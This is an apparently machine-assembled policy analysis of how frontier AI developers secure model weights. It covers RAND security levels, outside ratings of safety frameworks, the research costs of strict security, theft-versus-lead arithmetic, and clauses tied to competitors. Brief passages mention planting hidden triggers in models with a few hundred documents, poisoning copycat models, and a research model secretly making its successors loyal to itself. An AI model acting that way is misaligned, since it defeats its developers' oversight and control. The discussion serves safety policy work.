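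A defender of SL4 could reply that no company can reach SL5 soon enough. This may be a good reason to adopt SL4 as an interim target, but it does not make SL4 sufficient. A developer that accepted the critics' argument but could not reach SL5 would still have to decide whether to build the model.

AI also makes hacking cheaper. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. Some runs cost less than $50. Such cheap discoveries could weaken SL4 as well as the lower levels, though defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws.

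### Targets beyond the weights, and security today

Some critics also find the targets too narrow. The draft SL5 standard extends beyond weights partly because an attacker could poison the data that goes into a model, and a rival could use the model's answers to train a copy. It covers sabotage as well as theft. A developer that secured only its weights to SL5 could therefore still lose much of what a state would want.

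Other critics worry more about the gap between today's security and SL5 than about the choice between SL4 and SL5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most AI companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. It attributes the problem partly to incentives, because a company would have to make a massive investment to prevent harm that would fall largely on others. It concludes that governments probably need to help with incentives and expertise, though their involvement carries its own risks.

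*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* offers a guess that OpenAI's security is slightly above SL2. It describes Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 as entirely credible, though unsupported, but considers SL2 inadequate even against misuse of the models of the time. Google has since moved to level 2+ for misuse.

The same critique suggests that Anthropic excluded insiders from its ASL-3 Security Standard because it could not meet the old version. The timing of the change and Karnofsky's account are consistent with this motive but don't prove it.

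In an earlier talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force said that leading AI companies were not protected against priority operations by states and were not on track to have the option of SL5. One of her examples was a Google engineer who left with over 500 documents on chip design. RAND puts employees with sensitive access in OC3, so Google failed to stop an attacker two classes below the one SL5 should stop. The case is weaker evidence about weights, which are harder to smuggle out than documents.

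All these estimates are informed guesses by people without full access to the companies' systems, and a company's security could be a level higher or lower than its critics think.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

Two organizations regularly publish scores that cover all three frameworks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit focused on AI risk management, rates only the text of each framework. The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices more broadly.

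*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents SaferAI's method for scoring safety frameworks and its scores for 12 companies. The method uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion gets 0 percent if the framework does not mention it, 10 percent if the framework only acknowledges it, 50 percent if the framework takes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent if the approach is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher gives each initial score, and two others review it. The overall score is a weighted average.

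The Future of Life Institute relies on a panel of seven outside experts. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents and a survey that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all answered. The experts then give letter grades in the areas they know, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute averages their grades. For the area on safety frameworks, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but leaves the grading to the panel.

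| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SaferAI (2025)** | | | |
| Overall score | 34% | 20% | 33% |
| Describes how secure the weights must be | Below 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Shows that its security measures achieve this | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Has outsiders verify the measures | 25% | No process mentioned | 25% |
| Justifies its match between dangers and safeguards | 10% or below | 50% | 25% |
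| Would halt work if safeguards fall short | 50% | 25% or below | 50% |
| **Future of Life Institute (July 2026)** | | | |
| Safety framework | B- | C | C+ |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C |

A company's overall score from SaferAI is a poor guide to its score for security targets, meaning how secure the weights must be. Of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, Google has the lowest overall score but scores much better than the other two on security targets, because it refers to RAND's levels and gives reasons for each choice. OpenAI almost ties with Anthropic overall, but its 10 percent for security targets is the lowest of all 12 companies. SaferAI criticizes OpenAI for declining to specify what level of protection is sufficient, and notes that Anthropic never defined a target for ASL-4.

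The totals hide these differences partly because security targets count for so little. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced a SaferAI scoresheet from July 2025 that includes the weights. Risk analysis is 25 percent of the total, and security targets are 35 percent of 30 percent of 65 percent of that, or about 1.7 percent of the total. With those weights, a company that went from no security targets to perfect ones would gain less than two percentage points overall. SaferAI scores the security measures themselves separately, in another part of the total.

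SaferAI's scores also cannot settle the argument over SL5, because its researchers check whether a framework contains a commitment and acknowledge that a company can score well with commitments that are too weak. A company that recommended SL2 for automated AI research, and explained why, might do as well on this criterion as one that recommended SL5.

The top-scoring security target has the opposite problem. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, received 90 percent partly for promising that even a state-sponsored attacker would be "highly unlikely" to obtain its model's weights. Taken literally, the promise covers the top-priority operations that no company could stop when RAND wrote its 2024 report. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

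SaferAI gave Amazon the highest score for describing its security measures, 74 percent, compared with 40 percent each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon devotes nearly three pages to its infrastructure and names the encryption standards it uses. Such detail makes a company's promises easier to check, but it does not establish which attackers the measures would stop. Strong encryption of stored weights, for example, is little use against someone who can copy them while the model is running.

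The two raters disagree most visibly about Google. SaferAI scores Google at 20 percent, just below Meta's 21, while the Future of Life Institute's panel gives Google's framework a C and Meta's a C-. Stelling and colleagues, who look only for explicit commitments and mark Google down for discretionary wording, attribute differences like this to what each rater counts. Other raters also credit published research and documentation for individual models. If they are right, the disagreement is less about Google's security than about how much to trust a company that does more than it promises.

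Neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI can determine how secure the rated companies' weights are. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies spend on cybersecurity to protect weights because they rarely disclose it. SaferAI takes each framework at face value, so a company with excellent security and a vague policy would score worse than one with a detailed policy it ignores.

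### Anthropic's score after version 3.0

SaferAI's 34 percent score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, so it is not evidence that SaferAI marked Anthropic down for version 3.0.

Anthropic's score had already fallen between SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024 and its July 2025 edition, months before version 3.0. Even that decline is hard to attribute to the policy, because SaferAI changed its method between the two editions. The first covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers, and later ones only the framework. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the 34 percent score may be out of date.

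The Future of Life Institute's panel graded Anthropic after version 3.0. The institute recommended that the company reverse its retreat from pausing, and reviewers accused leading developers of a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's overall grade was C+, unchanged from the previous edition. This may be because the grade averages six areas, and Anthropic leads in five. The panel received its evidence on June 3, before version 3.4.

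Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. When Anthropic published version 3.0, Williams and Freund had feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. SaferAI says that if each company measures its risk against its competitors' practices, standards could gradually fall across the industry without any company appearing worse than the rest.

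### Does anyone rate the AI research thresholds separately?

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute do not separately score security at the AI research thresholds. SaferAI's score for security targets covers every kind of danger in a framework, from weapons to automated research. Some of its evidence comes from the AI research sections. To explain Google's high marks, SaferAI quotes the company's warning about what a thief could do with a model that speeds up progress. It also credits OpenAI for putting a number on Critical self-improvement. But readers cannot tell from the scores whether a company's target for AI research is better or worse than its target for weapons.

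METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' capabilities, compares the policies without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds provisions on weight security in 11 company policies and capability thresholds in nine. At least two companies therefore promise some security for weights without specifying which capabilities would require more. The count does not distinguish general good practice from a commitment to stop foreign intelligence services.

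In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR assessed Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR did not assess the security of the weights, but its findings matter for security because a target tied to a threshold has no effect until a company decides that a model has reached that threshold.

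Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent.

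Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been considering a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that such conversations could push people toward the answer that implied less risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic was inaccurate in stating that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

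METR accepted the overall conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. METR's review was partly independent. Anthropic shared unpublished material and could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

METR objected that Anthropic's report focused on whether the model could fully automate research, when progress could accelerate massively before then. For example, AI might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyze the results while humans still chose the overall direction. Under Google's framework, such a model might need only SL3 security, because it could not do all of a research team's work. Yet a state that stole it would only have to supply people to choose the direction. Waiting until full automation to move from SL3 to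 SL4 therefore looks late, even if SL4 is high enough.

### How the companies have responded

The companies have shown more interest in preparing for SL5 than in committing to it. Thiergart and colleagues thank Anthropic's deputy head of security, OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind for contributing to the draft standard, but add that these contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This would let them put off the decision but not the preparation, because some of the hardware and buildings take years to plan.

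Defending version 3.0 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from hard commitments, and replied that the company had always reserved the right to revise them. That is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it doesn't answer the critics who want SL5, because reserving that right doesn't make the weights harder for a state to steal.

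Anthropic has since begun to test what much stronger security would involve. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows and infrastructure under "extreme security practices". It had also studied which systems would take longest to adapt to networks with no outside connection. The company believes it broadly achieved the substance of its first goal, and says most of the effort went into prototype environments where it could run real workloads.

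## The view that stolen weights give a rival less than feared

The case for SL5 assumes that a state could gain years of progress from one stolen file. A more moderate view is that the advantage would be smaller and temporary, and that the security needed to stop a state would slow the developer's own research. Few people who make these arguments oppose strong security altogether. Several raise one reason for doubt and then answer it, so no writer defends the whole view.

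### Missing software and know-how

Weights are useless without software that can run them. A forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing*, considers a thief who gets only a list of labeled arrays of numbers. One participant guessed that making them work would take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the architecture was. Getting Google's open model Gemma to work properly took a decent amount of effort even with a published description and a faulty version of the software.

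That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate. According to the discussion, a thief who can take the weights can probably also take part of the code. A stolen model that does AI research could help rebuild the rest, but until the thief has it running, the thief has to rely on its own engineers and other models. This would hinder a criminal group much more than a state whose companies already run similar models.

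Know-how is harder to copy than software. Google's remark that research speeds up through workflows, not the model alone, is one version of this argument. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US government commission, gives the example of the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips. These machines are difficult to build even with stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience.

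But Lohn thinks this protection is weakening. Companies are writing down what their staff know so that AI agents can use it, and a thief can copy these records. A company that has automated its research will probably have written down more than most.

A thief also has to trust the stolen model. Lohn mentions studies in which researchers used just 250 documents to plant hidden triggers in models. He also mentions a leak of Anthropic's code that revealed a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. A state that let a stolen model write the code for its next models would risk building someone else's flaw into all of them. It could test the model first, but this would take time and might miss some flaws.

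### How far a shortage of chips limits the thief

A thief needs chips both to run the stolen model and to test the ideas it produces. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2025 showing that better methods have had the same effect as tripling computing power each year, and that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these give a 15-fold yearly gain.

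On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about two-fifths of this growth (ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.41). A thief who always had the leader's latest methods, but whose supply of chips stopped growing, would therefore advance at about two-fifths of the leader's pace. This estimate could be too low if automated research makes methods improve faster, or too high because the thief would need chips for experiments to adapt those methods or find new ones.

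DeepSeek, a Chinese company often cited as an example of success with few chips, saved a lot of computing power through good methods, but it also had far more hardware than the cost of one training run suggests. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, which left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

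One good reply to the argument about chips is that stolen weights already contain the results of the computing power spent on training them, so a thief needs chips to run the model but not to train it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that taking American models could let Chinese developers get around US export controls on chips.

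The other reply is that a state may already have enough chips. Lohn reports that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. He adds that, as of April 2026, China had bought none of the chips the US had recently allowed it to buy, apparently because its government wanted to support domestic chipmakers. China's shortage is therefore partly a choice, and its government might buy those chips if it had stolen a model worth running.

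### How quickly a stolen copy ages

Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to be about six months behind the leading American ones. If a rival could build an equally good model in that time, stealing one saves it only six months. Similarly, Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that other states have little reason to buy stolen weights if openly available models are only a couple of months behind.

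China may also care less about having the best model than American companies do. Lohn thinks Chinese developers are mainly trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for most purposes. But he sees a growing motive for theft, because the leading models now offer an advantage in hacking. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available when he testified, so China would have had to steal it to find out what it could do.

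These arguments are weakest for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of a model that makes research five times as fast at the company that built it. A country that was behind could steal the model, speed up its own research by the same factor and overtake the leader. The example assumes that the thief benefits as much as the developer, even with fewer chips and different workflows.

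### An example of the gap between two developers

Suppose a leading developer is 1 unit ahead of its rival and gains 2 units of progress a year, while the rival gains 1. After a year, the gap is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 units.

Now suppose the rival steals the leader's weights at the start. It catches up immediately, and the stolen model raises its pace to 1.5 units a year. After a year, the gap is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 units. That is 1.5 units smaller than it would have been without the theft, with 1 unit coming from catching up and 0.5 from faster research.

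The rival's pace after the theft depends on how many chips it has. The table assumes that a rival with as many chips as the leader would match the leader's pace, and that one with fewer would get a proportional share of the speed-up.

| Rival's situation | Its gain per year | Gap after one year | Gap after two years | Time until the leader is 1 unit ahead again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1 | 2 | 3 | Never loses this lead |
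| Theft, with a tenth of the leader's chips | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | About 13 months |
| Theft, with half the leader's chips | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Two years |
| Theft, with as many chips as the leader | 2 | 0 | 0 | Never |

Chips make less difference in the first year than the moderate view suggests. Even with a tenth of the leader's chips, the rival cuts the gap from 2 units to 0.9, because stealing the weights lets it catch up on the first day. Chips matter more over time, since they determine how quickly the leader pulls away again.

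The first-year result depends mostly on the assumption that the rival can build on the stolen model. Suppose instead that it can use the model as it is but has to develop its next one from its own earlier work. If the stolen model doesn't speed up its research, the rival needs a year to match it, and by then the gap is 2 units, the same as without the theft. If the stolen model raises the rival's pace to 1.5, the gap after a year is 1.5 units.

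The truth is probably in between. A thief can retrain a stolen model to add to its abilities, but a new model trained from scratch will depend on the thief's own methods. The view that stolen weights help a rival less than feared is therefore strongest for a model that does little to help build its successors. But a thief could very likely build on a model that can do all the work of a research team.

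### Algorithmic secrets

If a thief's own methods limit what it can build, the leader's methods may be more useful to it than the leader's weights. Aschenbrenner argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series, that within a few years the key algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than having 10 or 100 times as many chips. He concluded that these secrets needed strong protection years before the weights did.

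Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A thief who learned this method before its publication could have improved every model they trained afterward. Other secrets lose their value within weeks, when someone else discovers them or finds something better.

Aschenbrenner wants stricter security for both weights and methods. His argument implies that a company could protect its weights at SL4 and still lose its best methods because an employee talked too freely at a party. The experts RAND consulted thought even the weakest class of attacker had a good chance of getting secrets from people.

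Protecting methods against states would also be more disruptive than protecting weights. RAND's measures for ISL4, the level for secrets that corresponds to SL4, strictly limit foreign travel and require staff to report personal relationships. At ISL5, staff could not work on the secrets remotely and might have to live on site.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage reaches the opposite conclusion to Aschenbrenner's. He suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and he thinks weights are more realistic to protect because the files are so large and few people need direct access to them. He also points out that secrets are valuable only because they help someone make better weights or use them more effectively.

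Access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the methods behind it, according to RAND. Banerjee writes that a model trained on a company's internal documents might reveal the company's secrets to a thief who asked the right questions. A reader of his post doubted that current models' training data includes such secrets. But a company that wants a model to do its research has good reason to train it on its own code and experiments, so stealing that model could also give the thief many of the company's methods.

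### What strict security costs research

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes what researchers would face under security meant to stop states:

- They would wait for approval before running some experiments or using new tools.
- They could not take large amounts of data out of the secure network, in case it revealed too much about the weights.
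- They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams.
- They would have little or no use of the newest models to speed up their own work.

The last restriction matters most for a company that is automating its research, because automation requires giving the newest models a lot of work and access. Stricter limits on that access reduce what the company gains from the models.

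The post also argues that strict security could hurt safety research more than other research. Much safety research involves testing the most capable model in many ways, which requires wide access. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, could be especially difficult because researchers may need to export a lot of data about the model. If so, strict security would make theft less likely but leave the developer with a poorer understanding of its own model.

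Companies also worry about falling behind. Brundage writes that if a security measure slowed a company's research or product development by, say, 50 percent, the company would consider it untenable, because its closest competitors are only months behind. He adds that most measures slow work far less. He thinks some traditional methods would not work at all. For instance, American AI companies could not require a security clearance for everyone, because they depend on many researchers who are not US citizens.

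Drawing on his experience at Anthropic, Karnofsky worries in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's focus on weights led it to neglect many smaller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. He still considers weight security extremely important, but is no longer sure it should come first.

None of these writers measures the slowdown. RAND's experts generally agreed that algorithmic secrets needed very strong security and that it would have serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed those drawbacks.

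The example of the two developers gives a rough estimate of how much slowdown would be worth accepting. In the version where the rival has half the leader's chips, a theft reduces the leader's lead after a year by 1.5 units. If security slows the leader by a fraction *s*, the lead shrinks by 2*s* units. If the chance of theft is *p* without this security and zero with it, the expected loss from theft equals the loss from the slowdown when *s* = 0.75*p*.

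| Chance of theft without strict security | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 75% |

On these numbers, even Brundage's hypothetical 50 percent slowdown would be worth it if the chance of theft were above two-thirds. A company that expected only a 20 percent chance should accept no more than a 15 percent slowdown. The calculation covers only the leader's lead over its rival, so it leaves out other harms from theft, such as cyberattacks using the model, and any benefit of slower progress. Someone who thinks AI research is already moving too fast might not see the slowdown as a drawback.

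The Apollo Research member accepts the costs but considers them "a minimal price to pay" for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm. The lead that security protects could also benefit safety research. In the example, if the leader stopped after the first year to study its model, a rival that had stolen nothing would need two years to close its gap of 2 units, while a rival with the stolen weights and half the leader's chips would need four months to close its gap of 0.5 units.

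Brundage thinks the costs could be much lower if companies shared them. Governments could fund research on confidential computing, which protects data even while chips are processing it, and on open designs that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. Companies could also reserve the strictest measures for a few models. But a model that does AI research would probably be one of those few, and many of the company's researchers would also want to use it.

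### Sabotage as a higher priority

Karnofsky has also come to think that companies should focus more on preventing sabotage. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he distinguishes between confidentiality (keeping the weights secret) and integrity (making sure nobody has tampered with the model). He thinks integrity is worth more to a company acting alone, since a thief who fails at one company can try another.

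Integrity matters especially when AI does the research, because a model that builds its successors could secretly make them loyal to itself or to someone who had tampered with it. The Apollo Research member also thinks sabotage would be much easier than theft, because researchers have to bring large amounts of outside data into even a well-isolated network, and an attacker could corrupt some of it.

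This is an argument for different priorities, not for weaker security overall. Karnofsky says that many measures protect against both theft and sabotage. For example, strict control over who can access the weights makes them harder to copy or alter. Limits on how fast data can leave the network do much less against sabotage, so a company with his priorities might put them off.

### Racing and the concentration of power

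Some writers question whether securing weights would make the world safer. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that winning the race to build very powerful AI is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's model. Better security makes the winner's advantage last longer, which could encourage states to race harder. The paper presents this as a plausible side effect and does not claim that security does more harm than good. *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* also disputes the consensus that stronger security at the leading companies would be good.

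The risk of theft could also speed up the race. If a leader expects a rival to steal its model soon, it has less time to be careful and more reason to use the model quickly. The rival also has more reason to stay in the race, because it can hope to catch up by stealing the model. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the size of the lead. Secure weights might let a leader that is far ahead slow down, but if the two are close, they might make both hurry, because the winner would keep its advantage for longer.

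Strict security could also concentrate power, since a company or state that nobody can steal from might keep a decisive lead. Karnofsky says concentration of power is his biggest worry about AI, and that getting through the transition without large changes in the balance of power might be a good enough outcome. He doesn't argue for weaker security on these grounds, but someone who shared this goal might see theft as a crude way to preserve the balance.

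Theft would be a very unreliable way to spread power over AI. The thieves most likely to succeed are the leading intelligence services, and a member of Apollo Research expects them to keep a stolen model for themselves or perhaps share it with allies. Theft would then give the model to another powerful government, not to the public. Some security measures also limit the power of the company's own leaders. Anthropic recommends that nobody, including the chief executive, be able to copy or alter the weights alone, which makes it harder for a small group inside the company to take control of the model.

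## Whether one developer's security helps if rivals have none

When several developers have equally good models, a thief who cannot steal one company's weights may be able to steal another's. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all take account of their rivals when they explain the limits of their own security promises. This is reasonable when the leading models are about equal, but much less so when one developer is ahead.

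### Google's appeal to the whole field

Google recommends SL4 for a model that automates AI research, but emphasizes that this level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole." It doesn't say this specifically about SL3, which it recommends for a model that accelerates AI research. But Google believes its recommendations at every level will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them.

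The appeal dates back at least to version 2.0. When Google DeepMind announced that version in February 2025, it called security "a collective-action problem", a situation in which everyone would gain if all acted but each has too little reason to act alone. It argued that one developer's measures lose much of their value to society unless the others adopt them too, and urged developers to agree on common standards soon because the necessary security would take time to build. Version 1.0 did not recommend security levels for other companies to adopt.

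In the overview of version 3.1, Google calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good." A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Weight security fits this description fairly well, because a company pays the whole cost of protecting its model, while most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to everyone else.

Stressing the point most for SL4 makes sense, because it is the only level at which Google accepts substantial harm to innovation. But Google does not say whether it would adopt SL4 before its rivals did. Its rule for accepting risk would allow it to wait, since security can be adequate under that rule if it matches the security of similar models.

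### An example with three developers

Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each faces a 40 percent chance of theft, independently of the others. The chance that all three models stay safe is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 78 percent. Now suppose strong security would cut a developer's chance of theft to 5 percent. The last column of the table is calculated from unrounded figures.

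| Developers with strong security | Chance of at least one theft | Reduction due to the latest developer to act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | |
| One | 66% | 13 points |
| Two | 46% | 20 points |
| All three | 14% | 32 points |

The first developer to improve its security lowers the total chance of theft by only 13 percentage points, although it cuts its own chance to an eighth of what it was. The last developer lowers the total by 32 points with the same effort. A developer's security helps more when the others are already secure, because the thief then has fewer alternatives.

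This affects what it would take to get companies to act. Suppose each company cares only about the chance of a theft from any of the three, and will pay for strong security if its own action lowers that chance by enough. How much is enough depends on the cost:

| Reduction needed to justify the cost | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| 10 points | Each acts, whatever the others do |
| 16 points | None goes first, but if one does, the others have reason to follow |
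| 25 points | Each acts only if both of the others do |
| 40 points | None acts, even if the others have, although all three would gain if all did |

If the cost is worth 16 points, a government could solve the problem by paying one company to start. At 25 points, the companies could solve the problem themselves by promising to act together, since none would gain by breaking the promise. At 40 points, each would gain by breaking the promise, so someone would have to enforce it. Real companies have more reason to act alone than those in this example, because a company whose weights are stolen also loses some of its commercial lead.

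The example may still overstate the value of acting alone. If a thief makes one attempt and picks the weakest target, the chance of a theft stays at 40 percent until every developer is secure. One developer's security also helps less when there are more developers. With ten equal developers, the chance of at least one theft is 99.4 percent, and strong security at one of them lowers it only to 99.0 percent. Even if all ten had strong security, the chance would be about 40 percent.

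On the other hand, the example treats two thefts as no worse than one. It would probably be more dangerous for two rival states to each steal a model than for only one to do so. When one of the three companies acts, the expected number of thefts falls from 1.2 to 0.85, a reduction of 0.35 that does not depend on what the others do.

### When one developer is ahead

The most important assumption in the example is that the models are equal. If one developer has a clearly better model, a thief can get the best model only from that developer. Strong security there cuts the chance that it is stolen from 40 percent to 5 percent, even if neither rival improves its security.

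One company will probably have a model that can automate AI research before the others do. Until a rival catches up, that company's security alone determines whether such a model leaks, because its rivals' poor security exposes only weaker models. Google's appeal to the whole field therefore applies least to the company that will need SL4 first.

The leading developer's lead may be short, since the closest competitors are often only months apart. If the chance of theft over a year is 40 percent and the risk is constant, the chance over a six-month lead is 1 − √0.6, or about 23 percent, and strong security would reduce it to about 2.5 percent. Once a rival has an equal model, a thief can steal that one instead, so the leader's security may only have delayed the leak. But a six-month delay could be valuable if AI research is speeding up, and a model that automates research might also widen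 the lead.

A company may not know whether it is ahead, because its rivals keep their newest models to themselves, but it can average over the possibilities. If it thinks there is an even chance that it is ahead, and that otherwise it has two equal rivals with weak security, its own strong security is worth an average of 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 13 = 24 points. That is almost twice the 13 points it would be worth if the models were certainly equal.

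### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic introduced its own form of the argument in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. It argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful developer paused alone, it said, less careful ones would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Google argues that acting alone brings little benefit, while Anthropic argues that it can have serious drawbacks. Either claim could be true without the other. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it described had "not yet arisen", and it kept this sentence in version 3.4. It changed its policy because it considered the situation likely, before any rival had forced it to choose.

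Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model is one that meets Anthropic's AI research threshold. The last column uses the numbers from the three-developer example.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Must Anthropic delay its work if its protections fall short? | Reduction from strong security at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
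| "Anthropic in the lead" | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead | 35 points |
| "Competitors have strong safety measures" | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Yes | 32 points |
| "General upleveling" | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to match it | Depends on the other developers |

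Anthropic sensibly promises to delay in the two situations where its own security would make the most difference, but there is a gap between them. Suppose it has two equal rivals, one with strong security and one without. Strong security at Anthropic would lower the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points, yet neither promise would apply. The second would not apply because one competitor without strong security is enough to release Anthropic from it.

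Another difficulty is that Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies, and will have to use its best judgment. Since developers keep their newest models and much of their security secret, clear or strong evidence may be rare, and without it Anthropic has no obligation to delay. A stricter policy would require the company to assume it was ahead until it had evidence of an equal rival.

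In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in other situations. The current version says it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but does not promise to.

The third promise could raise standards before every competitor has acted. If Google reached SL4 and Anthropic could do the same at similar cost, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort, even if the cost were high for both. However, Google runs its own data centers, and a company that rents much of its computing power might find SL4 more expensive. The promise would then not apply.

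### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI added this clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above medium risk. Unlike Fortune's description, the clause also covers models that a rival has developed but not released.

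The clause has three conditions: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's. For weight security, the first condition should be the hardest to meet. Suppose OpenAI has strong security, while two equal rivals each have a 40 percent chance of theft. If OpenAI relaxed its security until its own chance of theft was 35 percent, it would still be more protective than either rival. But the chance of at least one theft would rise from 66 to 77 percent, and OpenAI would have to argue that this increase was not meaningful.

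The condition would be much easier to meet if a rival had published the weights of an equally capable model, because nobody would then need to steal OpenAI's. A rival merely offering the public such a model with few restrictions should not be enough. That might weaken the case for OpenAI's misuse safeguards, but the rival's customers would not have the weights, and the rival could still cut off their access.

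Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI remains more protective than a rival. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the security principles OpenAI has published are too general for anyone to judge its level of security. If so, they are also too general to compare its security with a rival's. An auditor with access to both companies could make the comparison, but the rival would have little reason to cooperate.

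OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' deployed models already pose and public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this judgment, so a rival's weak protection could influence a decision without OpenAI publicly announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

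OpenAI's planned revision of the framework may change this clause.

### Can every company wait for the others?

Promises that depend on rivals may leave every company waiting. Suppose the three developers in the example each promised to adopt strong security as soon as the other two had. If all three started with weak security, they could keep their promises forever without improving it. The same promises would give each developer a reason to maintain strong security if all three already had it.

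OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, which is that a rival's behavior can only lower the requirement OpenAI sets for itself. The clause still prevents OpenAI from falling to the rival's level.

Anthropic responds to the charge of waiting by arguing that a company that holds back alone gives the lead to less careful developers. Acting alone does put a company at a disadvantage. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. If this made OpenAI's progress 20 percent slower, the company would lose about 2.4 months a year against a rival without such monitoring. The actual loss is probably smaller, because progress also comes from better methods.

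But this answer defends continuing to develop models better than it defends weak security. In the example with equal models, one of the three developers could do any of the following while the other two kept weak security:

| The developer's choice | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Stop before it has a model worth stealing | 64% |
| Continue with strong security | 66% |
| Continue with weak security | 78% |

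Strong security achieves almost as much as stopping development, and the developer stays at the frontier. Anthropic's answer therefore depends on how long strong security takes to build. It is most persuasive if Karnofsky is right that protecting the weights from states within two years would require a pause or a near-pause.

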